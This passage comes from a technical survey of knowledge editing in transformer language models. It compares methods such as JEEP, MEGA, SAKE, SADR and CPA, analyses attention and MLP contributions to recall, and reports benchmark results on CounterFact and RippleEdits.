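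Shi and colleagues therefore edit MLPs where the two answers behave differently. Their method, JEEP, searches for two target vectors together, one for the last subject token in the low layers and one for the final token in the high layers. It limits the length of both, more tightly in the high layers. It then updates the low MLPs, measures what is still missing, and updates the high MLPs. If the vectors were found separately, each update could supply the whole change and the two would overshoot.

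The next table shows what each part contributes after 10,000 CounterFact edits in LLaMA-7B.

| Weights edited | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low MLPs only | 98.4% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| High MLPs only | 89.8% | 56.6% | 60.7% |
| Low and high MLPs, even sharing | 98.8% | 84.0% | 76.3% |
| Low and high MLPs (JEEP) | 99.8% | 85.4% | 75.7% |
| Low MLPs and high attention | 99.0% | 86.6% | 73.8% |

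Editing only the high MLPs was worse on every score, so later layers at the final token are a poor replacement for the storage site, though editing them as well can help. The scores for editing only the low MLPs are identical to MEMIT's in the same paper, which suggests that this version also spreads the change evenly across the low layers. The fairest comparison is therefore with the version of JEEP that spreads the change evenly, which gained 3.4 points on paraphrases with no loss on neighbouring facts. However, it edited more layers in total, and Shi and colleagues didn't test adding the extra layers elsewhere.

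The gain on paraphrases doesn't require editing late layers, however. PMET, which edits only early MLPs, scored 86.2% on the same test, slightly above JEEP, though its score on neighbouring facts was lower, at 73.2%. In GPT-J, PMET scored higher than JEEP on paraphrases (92.8% to 90.9%) but lower on neighbouring facts (71.4% to 73.1%). But on 10,000 zsRE edits in LLaMA-7B, JEEP had the best paraphrase score, at 93.2%, compared with 89.5% for MEMIT and 86.4% for PMET.

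The last row of the table reports a rare test of writing a fact into late attention weights. When Shi and colleagues edited attention output matrices instead of MLPs in the high layers, the paraphrase score rose by 1.2 points and the score on neighbouring facts fell by 1.9. Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off in PMET's ablation when they added attention edits in early layers. So late attention can store part of an edit about as well as late MLPs can, at least when the low MLPs have already changed the information that attention reads from the subject.

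## Measuring how an edit changes the path of recall

Benchmark scores show which answers an edit changes, but not how the edited model produces them. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extracted the connections a model needs for an answer and compared them before and after an edit. Cao and colleagues measured how much each attention and MLP layer adds to the probability of the new object, then used the results to design their own editing method.

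### Extracting a knowledge circuit

A knowledge circuit is a small set of connections between heads and MLPs that can produce an answer without the rest of the model. Each component's input is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components, and each term in that sum counts as one connection.

To test the connection from a head in layer 3 to the MLP in layer 9, for example, Yao and colleagues take the head's output out of that MLP's input and leave it in the input of every other component. The connection's score is the log-probability that the answer $o$ loses:

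$$S(e) = \log p(o) - \log p_{\text{without }e}(o).$$

If the score is below a threshold (they tried 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02), they delete the connection permanently and test the next one on what remains. With the highest threshold, a single deletion can lower the answer's probability by at most about 2%, though these losses can add up.

The order in which paths are tested affects the resulting circuit. If two paths can each supply the answer, deleting the first has little effect because the second still works, but the second then becomes essential. The circuit is therefore one sufficient path, and the model may have others. Hochman and colleagues found this to be the case for most facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

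Yao and colleagues tested circuits for 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 medium, counting an answer as correct if it was among the top ten tokens. With less than 10% of the model's connections, the circuits averaged 0.73 on the prompts used to build them, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On new prompts they averaged 0.47, slightly above the full model's 0.44, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. Results on new prompts varied widely by kind of knowledge. The circuit for the languages of countries scored 0.75, compared with 0.16 for the full model, but the circuit for the inside colours of fruits scored only 0.13, compared with 0.93.

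A circuit can outperform the full model because the procedure also deletes connections with negative scores, which work against the answer. In a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a connection that still carries Paris lowers the probability of Rome, so the procedure will tend to delete it. This means we can't use a circuit extracted for the new object to determine whether a route to the old one survives the edit.

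### From "Controller" to "Intel" in GPT-2 medium

In the unedited model, the circuit for "The official language of France is" largely fits the three-step account. A head in layer 7 responds to the relation and outputs names of languages, such as "Arabic". It strongly influences a head in layer 14, which attends from the final token to "France" and whose output already contains "French". Yao and colleagues use the term "mover heads" for heads that bring information from the subject to the final token. The MLP in layer 17 combines the mover heads' output with other information, after which "French" is the top prediction. Heads in layers 18 and 20 help to raise its probability further.

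The model was then edited to complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel". Before the edit, it assigned "Intel" almost no probability. A mover head in layer 15 attended to "Controller" and copied that word to the final token.

After an edit with ROME, the same head output "Intel". The new object built up gradually over the layers after the edited one and became the top prediction at layer 15. The head's output changed because the head reads the subject's vector, which ROME had changed. ROME had not changed the head's own weights.

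Fine-tuning the MLP in layer 0 produced the same answer by a different path. That MLP's output alone gave "Intel" a score above 10, and "Intel" was immediately the top token in the residual stream. Yao and colleagues also edited layers 6, 12 and 18 with both methods. After fine-tuning, the new object jumped towards the top of the ranking at the edited layer, but after ROME it peaked a few layers later.

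The delay makes sense if a head has to carry ROME's change from the subject to the final token. Fine-tuning doesn't need this step because it can change the MLP's output at every token, including the last. In layer 0, the MLP's input at "by" has passed through only one attention layer and probably reflects little more than the word itself and some of its context. An edit there could easily produce "Intel" after many prompts that end in "created by".

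Both the fine-tuned model and the model edited with ROME gave Intel as the creator of Windows Server. This is a single prompt about another computing product with the same relation, so it resembles a test on a neighbouring subject. Yao and colleagues take the error as a sign that edits may add a signal to the circuit without altering what the model has stored.

The Intel example can't settle that, because the model had no stored answer for the edit to remove or leave behind. Intel did create the Platform Controller Hub, but the unedited model apparently didn't know it, and its mover head was copying part of the subject's name.

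Another of their cases does replace a known fact. They changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China, then asked for the official currency of his home country. Before the edit, a mover head extracted the currency and the model answered correctly. After the edit, that head extracted "China", and the model answered "China". The edited object displaced the answer to a different question, much as in He and colleagues' trials with copies of an edit in six layers.

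The model may not have been reasoning in two steps to begin with. Yao and colleagues found that it could still answer such questions when they deleted the words for the first step, leaving a prompt like "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is". If Mugler's vector already contained information about French currency, changing his country would not have updated that information.

All these observations depend on the logit lens, which can miss information in early and middle layers. "Intel" may have been present in the subject's vector soon after ROME's edit, in a form that the lens could decode only after a head had processed it. The lens is more reliable in the later layers, where the mover head's output changes from "Controller" to "Intel".

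### Dividing an answer's probability among layers

Cao and colleagues measured many edits at once, with a score from Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. It applies the logit lens just before and just after a component adds its output, and records the change in a token's log-probability. For a token $y$, the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$ score

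$$C^l_{\text{attn}}(y) = \log p(y \mid h^{l-1}+a^l) - \log p(y \mid h^{l-1}),$$

$$C^l_{\text{MLP}}(y) = \log p(y \mid h^{l}) - \log p(y \mid h^{l-1}+a^l).$$

Each score is measured from the vector where the previous one ended, so the scores of all layers add up exactly to $\log p(y \mid h^L) - \log p(y \mid h^0)$, the total gain in log probability from the first vector to the last. However, each component's share of this gain depends on when it acts.

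Suppose Paris and Rome are the only possible answers, with scores of 4 and 0 before the softmax. An attention layer and then an MLP each add 3 to the score for Rome.

| Step | Score for Paris | Score for Rome | Change in log-probability of Rome | Change in log-probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Attention adds 3 to Rome | 4 | 3 | +2.70 | −0.30 |
| MLP adds 3 to Rome | 4 | 6 | +1.19 | −1.81 |

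Attention and the MLP write the same thing, but attention gets 70% of the credit for Rome because it acts first. Neither component lowers the score for Paris, which loses probability only because Rome gains it. The MLP still appears to suppress Paris, and a component that did lower the score for Paris could look the same.

High-scoring components do affect the model's answers. When Yu and Ananiadou set the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each prompt to zero in Llama-7B, the average probability of the right answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. None of the seven other rankings they tried produced as large a drop.

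### What four editors have in common

Cao and colleagues compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing in GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B, making one edit at a time. Fine-tuning changed only one MLP in each model, in layer 0 of GPT2-XL and layer 21 of LLaMA2-7B. The in-context editor, IKE, puts the new fact and 16 worked examples in front of the question and leaves the weights unchanged.

For each editor, they subtracted the unedited model's scores for the new and old objects from the edited model's. They measured the scores at the final token and averaged over about 50 successful edits, with about 50 failed edits for comparison. They used only facts that the unedited model had answered correctly, so each edit had to replace a correct answer, unlike in the Intel example.

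In successful edits, middle and late attention layers provided most of the gain for the new object, whichever editor was used. MLPs at the final token added almost nothing in GPT2-XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. Attention and MLPs in the middle layers both lowered the log-probability of the old object. Cao and colleagues describe this as joint suppression of the original fact, though part of the drop may be the softmax effect in the example above. Comparing the components' effects on the raw scores would help show whether it is.

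In most prompts, what ROME or MEMIT writes into an MLP at the last subject token can affect the final token only through the output of attention heads, whose weights the edit leaves unchanged. Attention's large share therefore doesn't mean that its weights store the edited fact.

The measurement does show in what form the information arrives. The small MLP contributions suggest that in GPT2-XL, the heads mostly deliver a vector that the output layer can already read as the new object, "Rome". In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, by contrast, MLPs at the final token turn what the heads deliver into dates. *One Mask to Rule Them All*, a 2026 study of edited models, also found that attention contributions rise sharply after the edited layer, while those of later MLPs stay broadly similar.

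Attention also contributes heavily in unedited models. In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou's neuron scores totaled 6.9 for attention and 3.6 for MLPs on prompts about countries, 6.7 and 2.5 on languages, and 5.5 and 5.1 on capitals. On prompts about numbers, the totals were 2.4 for attention and 6.5 for MLPs. A successful edit therefore seems to use much the same path as ordinary recall of facts about countries, languages and capitals.

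In their other experiment, Yu and Ananiadou looked for the MLP neurons in shallow layers that activate the important attention neurons in higher layers. Disabling 1,000 of these MLP neurons, chosen separately for each prompt, cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 95% in both GPT2-large and Llama-7B, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. The heads with the largest direct effect on the answer still depended on input from earlier MLPs.

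None of this rules out that heads store facts. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that both attention and MLP layers can store knowledge, partly because switching off the top 1% of heads for one kind of knowledge roughly halved the probability of the right answers and did much less harm to unrelated kinds. But switching off heads that only extract countries from the subject's vector would produce the same result. To distinguish storage from extraction, an experimenter would have to find a head that still produces Paris after the subject's vector no longer contains it. Cao and colleagues averaged over whole layers and dozens of facts, so their results would not reveal such a head.

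### MEGA

Cao and colleagues reasoned that if attention in the middle and late layers delivers the new object, an editor could intervene there directly. Their method, MEGA, changes activations while the model runs, without changing any weights. It builds on the earlier editor in *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025), which changes activations only at the last layer.

SAKE treats an edit as a map between two groups of activations. For the Eiffel Tower, the source group would come from about 100 paraphrases of "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The target group comes from the same paraphrases with a preceding instruction not to mention Paris and to repeat a sentence that ends in "Rome". SAKE collects the final token's vector each time and fits a map

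$$m(h) = Ah + b$$

that gives the source group the same mean and covariance as the target group. In one dimension, this means shifting the average and rescaling the spread. When a new prompt arrives, a scope detector measures how far its embedding lies from the centre of the paraphrases. If the distance is below a threshold, SAKE applies the map, and otherwise the model runs unchanged.

MEGA keeps the detector and this kind of map, but applies the maps at the final token over a range of layers (15 to 40 in GPT2-XL and 13 to 31 in LLaMA2-7B). In each layer, it adjusts the attention output so that adding it to the residual stream gives the mapped vector. It fits the maps in a space reduced to 512 dimensions.

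The table gives the results for 120 CounterFact edits. The edits were made one at a time, except with the two steering methods, which store a map instead of changing weights. The doubt prompts come after the new object. The first contains a claim that the new object is wrong and a request for the model to think again, and the second contains a firm claim that the old object is correct.

| Model | Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Facts that should not change | First doubt prompt | Second doubt prompt |
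|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| GPT2-XL | SAKE | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT2-XL | MEGA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA2-7B | ROME | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MEMIT | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA2-7B | SAKE | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
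| LLaMA2-7B | MEGA | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

MEGA scores higher than ROME on paraphrases, by 0.13 in GPT2-XL and 0.10 in LLaMA2-7B. Its specificity is about the same as ROME's in GPT2-XL (0.87 versus 0.86) and slightly lower in LLaMA2-7B. The paraphrase comparison slightly favors MEGA, because MEGA fits its maps to many paraphrases of each fact, while ROME uses one statement with various openings.

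The gap is widest on the doubt prompts, probably largely because of the scope detector. A doubt prompt repeats the edited statement, so its embedding can fall within the threshold. The map then pushes the final token towards the new object, regardless of the rest of the prompt. ROME has no scope detector, so its edit has to compete with the rest of the prompt. SAKE uses the same detector but steers only the last layer, and it does almost as well as MEGA on these prompts, so the choice of middle and late attention can explain little of the advantage.

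The detector also seems to determine the specificity score. In LLaMA2-7B, every variant of MEGA that Cao and colleagues tested scored 0.888, even those that failed to make the edits at all. In GPT2-XL, variants that worked well mostly scored close to 0.871, whichever layers they steered. The most likely explanation is that the detector wrongly admits 11% to 13% of the unrelated prompts, and steering then changes nearly all of the answers to those prompts. Scialanga and colleagues also say the detector is the main influence on specificity in SAKE.

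### Steering only the MLPs

Cao and colleagues also used the maps to steer the final token's attention output alone, its MLP output alone, and its whole residual stream. The scores below are for CounterFact paraphrases.

| Vector steered | GPT2-XL, layers 15–40 | GPT2-XL, layers 31–47 | LLaMA2-7B, layers 13–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with residual stream (MEGA) | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.913 |
| Attention output | 0.792 | 0.267 | 0.825 |
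| Residual stream | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.779 |
| MLP output | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

Steering the MLP outputs failed almost completely. On the edited prompts, it succeeded in 3.3% of cases over layers 15 to 40 of GPT2-XL and in none over layers 13 to 31 of LLaMA2-7B. This agrees with the attribution scores, in which MLPs at the final token contributed little to the new object.

The ablation result is compatible with the success of ROME, which also works through an MLP. ROME changes what the MLP writes at the last subject token, early enough for attention heads to read it. The ablation changes what MLPs write at the final token, while heads are still reading or after they have done most of it. It therefore tests the role of MLPs where the fact is extracted, and is not evidence against MLPs as the place where the fact is stored.

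The target activations may also favour attention. SAKE's target prompts already contain the new object, so attention only has to copy it to the final token. If MEGA collects its targets the same way, as its description suggests, the attention outputs would contain "Rome" and the MLP outputs might contain very little of it. Steering the MLPs would then fail even if they played a larger part than attention in recalling facts from the model's weights.

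When only attention was steered, the paraphrase score depended heavily on the choice of layers. In GPT2-XL, it was 0.792 for layers 15 to 40, but 0.075 for layers 0 to 25 and 0.267 for layers 31 to 47. Steering the attention output of a single layer did not raise success on the edited prompts above 1% at any of the seven layers tested from 0 to 30. So the new object has to enter through many layers, perhaps because the unsteered heads keep adding the old one.

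But MEGA itself, which also accounts for the residual stream, did exactly as well in layers 31 to 47 as in layers 15 to 40, the range indicated by the attribution results. MEGA can make up any difference between the current residual stream and the target, including what earlier layers left there. In effect, it overwrites the final token's state, which also works in late layers. Its success therefore reveals less about attention than its name for the vector suggests.

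### Uneven results on RippleEdits

Cao and colleagues also tested 120 edits from the part of RippleEdits that covers well-known entities. The two kinds of two-step question in the table come from this benchmark. Compositionality I questions ask about the new object, and Compositionality II questions describe the subject without naming it.

| Model | Editor | Edited prompt | Two-step, first kind | Two-step, second kind | Aliases | Other relations |
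|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| GPT2-XL | SAKE | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| GPT2-XL | MEGA | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA2-7B | ROME | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA2-7B | SAKE | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MEGA | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

MEGA improves on ROME most clearly for questions that don't name the subject, where ROME scored 0.00 and 0.04. ROME's key may never arise when the model processes these prompts, or may arise only after the edited layer. MEGA acts at the final token and doesn't need the subject's name, as long as the detector recognizes the question.

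MEGA also benefited from its training prompts, which for this test included ten logical consequences of each edit. Such prompts don't always help an editor that writes to MLPs. When Scialanga and colleagues gave MEMIT the same kind of prompts in GPT2-XL, it still scored zero on two-step questions of the second kind and did worse than ROME on every measure. This makes sense because many of the added prompts share a subject and so compete for one key.

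On the first kind of two-step question, MEGA scored far below SAKE in GPT2-XL and below ROME in LLaMA2-7B. In LLaMA2-7B, it also damaged other facts about the subject more than ROME did, scoring 0.33 to ROME's 0.53. A detector based on the distance between prompts may not reliably distinguish a question about Prince's sibling from one about his mother. Averaged over all five measures, MEGA and SAKE both scored 0.50 in GPT2-XL, while in LLaMA2-7B MEGA scored 0.42 and ROME scored 0.50.

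Steering the whole residual stream in layers 15 to 40 of GPT2-XL gave a higher average, 0.56. Cao and colleagues kept the attention version as their main method because it fits their account of the mechanism best. These averages should be read with caution, because one variant that steered only MLPs made just 2 of the 120 edits and still scored 1.00 on aliases.

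## Attention drift and wrong answers to unrelated questions

The attention layers that carry an edit's new object to the final token can also do so when the question is about something else, leading the model to answer incorrectly. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trace many of these errors to attention drift, in which heads attend too strongly to the edited subject. They add a penalty to the editing procedure to limit this drift.

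### Two tests that mention the edited subject

The usual specificity test misses this problem because its prompts don't contain the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, researchers ask the model where the Louvre is, and the model never computes the edited key. Wang and colleagues therefore use two further tests.

- The relation test asks about another attribute of the edited subject, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is".
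- The distraction test puts the edited sentence before a question about a different subject, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in".

In both tests, the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the edit's new object. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already found in 2023 that edited models do worse when the edited subject appears in the prompt.

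Wang and colleagues combined CounterFact with a second dataset to get 1,683 facts, and edited one fact at a time. They used GPT-4 to remove test questions whose answers the edit might legitimately change. For example, editing the chemist Carl Bosch's citizenship could reasonably change the model's answer about his birthplace, but not about his gender.

In GPT-J, a single ROME edit lowered the relation score from 79.73% to 11.94% and the distraction score from 61.99% to 30.42%. The usual score on neighbouring subjects fell only slightly, from 82.43% to 80.26%. On the relation test, the edited model gave the new object an average probability of 48.4% and the true answer 3.3%. On the distraction test, it gave the new object an average of 24.9% and the true answer 10.5%.

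In the distraction test, putting the false sentence first lowers GPT-J's score on neighbouring subjects by about 20 points even without an edit, and the edit lowers it by another 32 points.

The relation score depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Causal Path Alignment* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 52.8% for ROME in GPT-J on a different set of questions, using a similar criterion. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, but a fall from 79.73% to 11.94% on the same questions is a serious failure.

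### From copied activations to restored attention

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-J edited with ROME at layer 5, in three steps.

They first copied activations from the edited model into the original one. They ran the edited model on a test prompt and saved the outputs of its MLP and attention layers. Then they ran the original model on the same prompt, replacing its outputs at one token over six neighbouring layers with the saved ones. On the distraction test, the full edit lowered the true answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs near the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs at the final token in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74.

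The two effects add up to more than the total because they lie on the same path. The edited MLP changes the subject's vector, which later heads read. Copying a head's output therefore shows where the error reaches the final token, but not whether the head attends to different tokens or reads different content from the same ones, because the copied output includes both changes.

The next step looked at attention weights alone. Wang and colleagues measured drift as

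$$\sum_l\sum_h D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(W_{l,h}\,\|\,W^*_{l,h}\big),$$

where $W_{l,h}$ and $W^*_{l,h}$ are the weights that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to each earlier token, seen from the final token, before and after the edit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two sets of weights are equal and grows as they separate. Across prompts, drift correlated with the probability of the wrong answer at 0.49 on the distraction test and 0.62 on the relation test, which corresponds to 24% and 38% of the variance.

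Wang and colleagues then took the largest change in any head's attention to the last subject token in each layer, and summed these changes across layers. This sum correlated with the wrong answer at 0.55 on the distraction test and 0.53 on the relation test. For all other tokens, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.42. They conclude that a few heads with extreme drift matter more than the total drift over all heads. The distraction test supports this (0.55 against 0.43 for the total), but the difference on the relation test is small (0.53 against 0.50).

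A correlation could arise because a stronger edit both attracts more attention and makes the new object more probable. To check this, Wang and colleagues measured how far the edit had moved the hidden state. On the distraction test, this distance had almost no correlation with the wrong answer (0.01), so the size of the edit can't explain the link there. On the relation test, the correlation was 0.31, so edit size could still explain the link.

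The last step is the strongest evidence because it intervenes on attention directly. Wang and colleagues put the original model's attention weights back into the edited model over ten consecutive layers and left everything else edited. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the wrong answer's post-edit probability by 54.0% on one test and 89.6% on the other. They don't say which figure belongs to which test, but 54.0% appears to be for the distraction test, based on the order of their other results.

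The change in the true answer's probability supports the same conclusion. The probability rose by 28.6% on one test and 739.2% on the other. Only the relation test starts low enough for the larger rise to be plausible, which would take the probability from 3.3% to about 28%. But 28% is about three times the unedited model's 8.8%, so the restoration trial may have used a different sample of prompts.

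Restoring only the final token's pre-softmax attention score for the last subject token had nearly the same effect as restoring all the attention weights. Extra attention to the edited subject therefore causes much of the failure. Changed content may still cause more than the remaining 10% on the relation test, because the split between attention weight and content depends on which one changes first. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the model still gave the new object on the edited prompt after they restored attention. If it didn't, restoring attention may just have disabled the edit.

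### Edits that cannot optimize attention

A further experiment tested whether ROME produces drift because its search for a target vector can succeed by attracting the attention of later heads.

Wang and colleagues blocked this route for 100 edits to a GPT-2 model by stopping gradients from passing through the attention weights. Gradient descent could then improve only the content that heads read from the subject. The new object reached a probability of 95% in roughly half of the edits.

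| Facts | Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Distraction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | None | 18.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| Easier half | ROME | 100% | 100% | 16.0% |
| Easier half | ROME, no gradient through attention | 100% | 91.0% | 40.3% |
| Harder half | None | 14.3% | 13.6% | 54.5% |
| Harder half | ROME | 98.4% | 90.9% | 9.0% |
| Harder half | ROME, no gradient through attention | 71.4% | 77.2% | 37.7% |

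ROME's increase in attention to the subject was apparently unnecessary for the easier half of the facts, but blocking the gradient lowered edit success by 27 points for the harder half. Facts that were harder to edit with the gradient blocked also tended to show more attention drift under ordinary ROME, with a correlation of 0.748.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* claims that over-attention makes edits work, which fits the harder facts better than the easier ones. But attention may have drifted in the easier edits too, because blocking the gradient doesn't hold attention fixed.

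### A penalty on the heads that drift most

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), which adds a penalty to the search for the target vector. The method still makes an ordinary edit to an MLP's weights and leaves the attention heads' weights unchanged.

In each layer, SADR finds the largest attention weight from the final token of the edited prompt to the last subject token across the original model's heads. During the search, it penalizes only heads that exceed this maximum. If the maximum in a layer is 0.30, SADR does not penalize a head whose weight on "Tower" rises from 0.05 to 0.25, but it does penalize one whose weight rises from 0.30 to 0.60.

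For a candidate MLP output $z$, the added term is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SADR}}(z) = \frac1N\sum_{j}\sum_l\sum_{h\in H_l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(W_{l,h}\,\|\,W^{z}_{l,h}\big),$$

where $j$ runs over $N$ random openings placed before the edited prompt, $H_l$ contains the penalized heads in layer $l$, and $W^z_{l,h}$ are the final token's attention weights with $z$ in place. The editor minimizes its usual loss plus $\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SADR}}$. With ROME, $\gamma$ is 0.01 for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and 0.04 for Llama3-8B, and the search runs for 80 steps instead of 20.

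Even with a $\gamma$ of 0.01, the attention penalty can match the prediction loss once the new object is very likely. If the head that goes from 0.30 to 0.60 divides its attention between "Tower" and one other token, its divergence is 0.18 and its penalty is 0.0018. When the new object has a probability of 99%, the loss for predicting it is 0.010, which is about the total penalty from six such heads.

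Penalizing every head, including those with little drift, gave lower edit success and specificity than penalizing only the selected heads. Some change in attention is therefore harmless, or even useful to the edit.

The table gives the results for ROME.

| Model | Editor | Paraphrase | Neighbouring subjects | Relation test | Distraction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 17.70% | 82.43% | 79.73% | 61.99% |
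| GPT-J | ROME | 99.58% | 80.26% | 11.94% | 30.42% |
| GPT-J | ROME with SADR | 96.36% | 80.86% | 27.75% | 49.35% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 9.48% | 87.17% | 92.66% | 64.25% |
| Llama3-8B | ROME | 99.52% | 82.19% | 29.38% | 52.21% |
| Llama3-8B | ROME with SADR | 96.90% | 83.18% | 47.67% | 58.51% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | None | 17.64% | 80.62% | 83.76% | 58.34% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | ROME | 98.75% | 72.67% | 15.11% | 8.84% |
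| GPT-NeoX-20B | ROME with SADR | 96.13% | 73.96% | 34.89% | 34.95% |

SADR recovered 52% to 60% of ROME's loss on the distraction test, but only 23% to 29% on the relation test. Wang and colleagues emphasize relative gains of up to 295.8%. That figure comes from the distraction test in GPT-NeoX, where the final score was still 23 points below the unedited model's.

SADR also helped MEMIT and PMET, usually by less. With MEMIT in GPT-J, the relation score rose from 25.78% to 34.68% and the distraction score from 38.00% to 47.35%. (Two other tables in the paper print Llama3-8B's MEMIT scores in GPT-J's row.) With MEMIT in GPT-NeoX, the distraction score rose only from 16.22% to 18.49%, so penalizing drift doesn't always solve distraction, even though that is the problem it suits best.

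Attention drift also occurs with methods other than locate-then-edit. Wang and colleagues added an attention penalty to the training of MEND and WISE in GPT-J. The penalty raised MEND's relation score from 24.46% to 39.73% and WISE's from 25.24% to 36.44%.

SADR weakens edits on paraphrased prompts more than the paraphrase scores suggest. In GPT-J the score fell by only 3 points, but the average probability of the new object on paraphrases fell from 76.93% to 53.73%. On the edited prompt, that probability barely changed, from 99.39% to 99.26%. With SADR, the model still usually prefers the new object when a user rewords the question, but less strongly.

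Limiting attention with SADR does more than weaken the edit, at least in the 500 facts Wang and colleagues tested. They compared SADR with ordinary ROME weakened by fewer search steps, a lower learning rate or a stronger penalty on "is a" prompts. For a given probability of the new object on edited prompts and paraphrases, SADR gave better specificity than any of these.

### Why most relation errors remain

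Attention to "Tower" is a mistake when the question is about the Louvre, and reducing it lets the model read the right subject. But heads have to attend to "Tower" to answer a question about the tower's colour. If the vector there now promotes New York whatever the relation, or no longer contains a usable colour, the answer will be bad even when attention is normal.

Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that edits may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. Two of their results fit this explanation. The size of the change to the hidden state correlated with errors on the relation test but not on the distraction test. Increasing $\gamma$ sixteenfold, from 0.005 to 0.08, raised ROME's relation score in GPT-J only from 33.83% to 34.13% on a sample of 500 facts. If the problem were that the heads were penalized too weakly, the stronger penalty should have helped more.

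The restoration experiment is evidence against the view that the subject's edited content causes most of the errors, if the 89.6% figure comes from the relation test. In that case, most of the wrong answer's probability disappeared even though the edited content stayed in place.

SADR may leave much of the drift in place, which would reconcile these results. The restoration replaced the attention weights of every head in ten layers, on the test prompt itself. SADR computes its penalty only on the edited prompt, and it allows any head to rise to the layer's original maximum. A head might therefore stay within bounds on "Eiffel Tower is located in" and still over-attend on "The color of Eiffel Tower is". Wang and colleagues don't report how much drift remains on relation prompts after SADR, so it is unclear how much of the failure this explains. Drift clearly causes part of the relation errors,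 and changed content probably contributes to the rest.

### Remedies that change what the subject's vector contains

In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu and colleagues, from the group behind the relation-focused editor RETS, blame wrong answers to unrelated questions on a "subject-dominant shortcut", in which the edited model maps the subject to the new object almost regardless of the relation. They traced 100 facts in GPT2-XL and Qwen2.5-7B before and after ROME edits and found that the causal effect of MLP outputs grew far more at the last subject token than at the last relation token.

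Their own scores suggest that the shortcut is often incomplete, since Qwen2.5-7B edited with ROME still preferred the original answer for 70.7% of other relations. Their remedy, CPA, replaces ROME's single search with two. In GPT-J it works as follows:

1. Search for a vector at the last relation token in layer 11 that makes the model give the new object.
2. Search for an MLP output at the last subject token in layer 6 that reproduces this vector in layer 11.

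The MLP output then only has to produce the right state in layer 11. Drawing the attention of heads in higher layers towards the subject doesn't lower the loss, so CPA may also reduce drift, although Liu and colleagues didn't measure attention weights.

CPA raised ROME's score on questions about other relations from 52.8% to 83.5% in GPT-J and from 70.7% to 92.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. The score on neighbouring subjects also rose, by 2.7 points in GPT-J and 1.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. Edit success fell by only 0.4 points in GPT-J but by 3.6 in Qwen2.5-7B. The main comparison doesn't include SADR or a paraphrase score, the measure that showed SADR's drawback.

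It does include Learn the Inference (LTI), from *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025). They describe the problem as overfitting, in which the edited model gives the new object too high a probability because the editor learned a direct link from the edited statement to its answer. LTI guides the edited model to recall the new fact the way an unedited model uses a fact from its prompt. Added to ROME in GPT-J, it scored 82.5% on other relations, almost the same as CPA. In GPT2-XL it scored 57.2%, well below CPA's 72.2%.

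Such scores can improve without the right answer becoming likely. Liu and colleagues also used EVOKE, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for overfitting. According to *REACT* (2025), one of its tasks checks whether a misleading context makes the model favour the edit's new object. In GPT-J, CPA reduced the probability of the edit's new object on EVOKE's questions from 53.1% to 7.8%, but the probability of the correct answer rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) questions specificity measures that rely on annotated correct answers, as the relation and distraction tests do.

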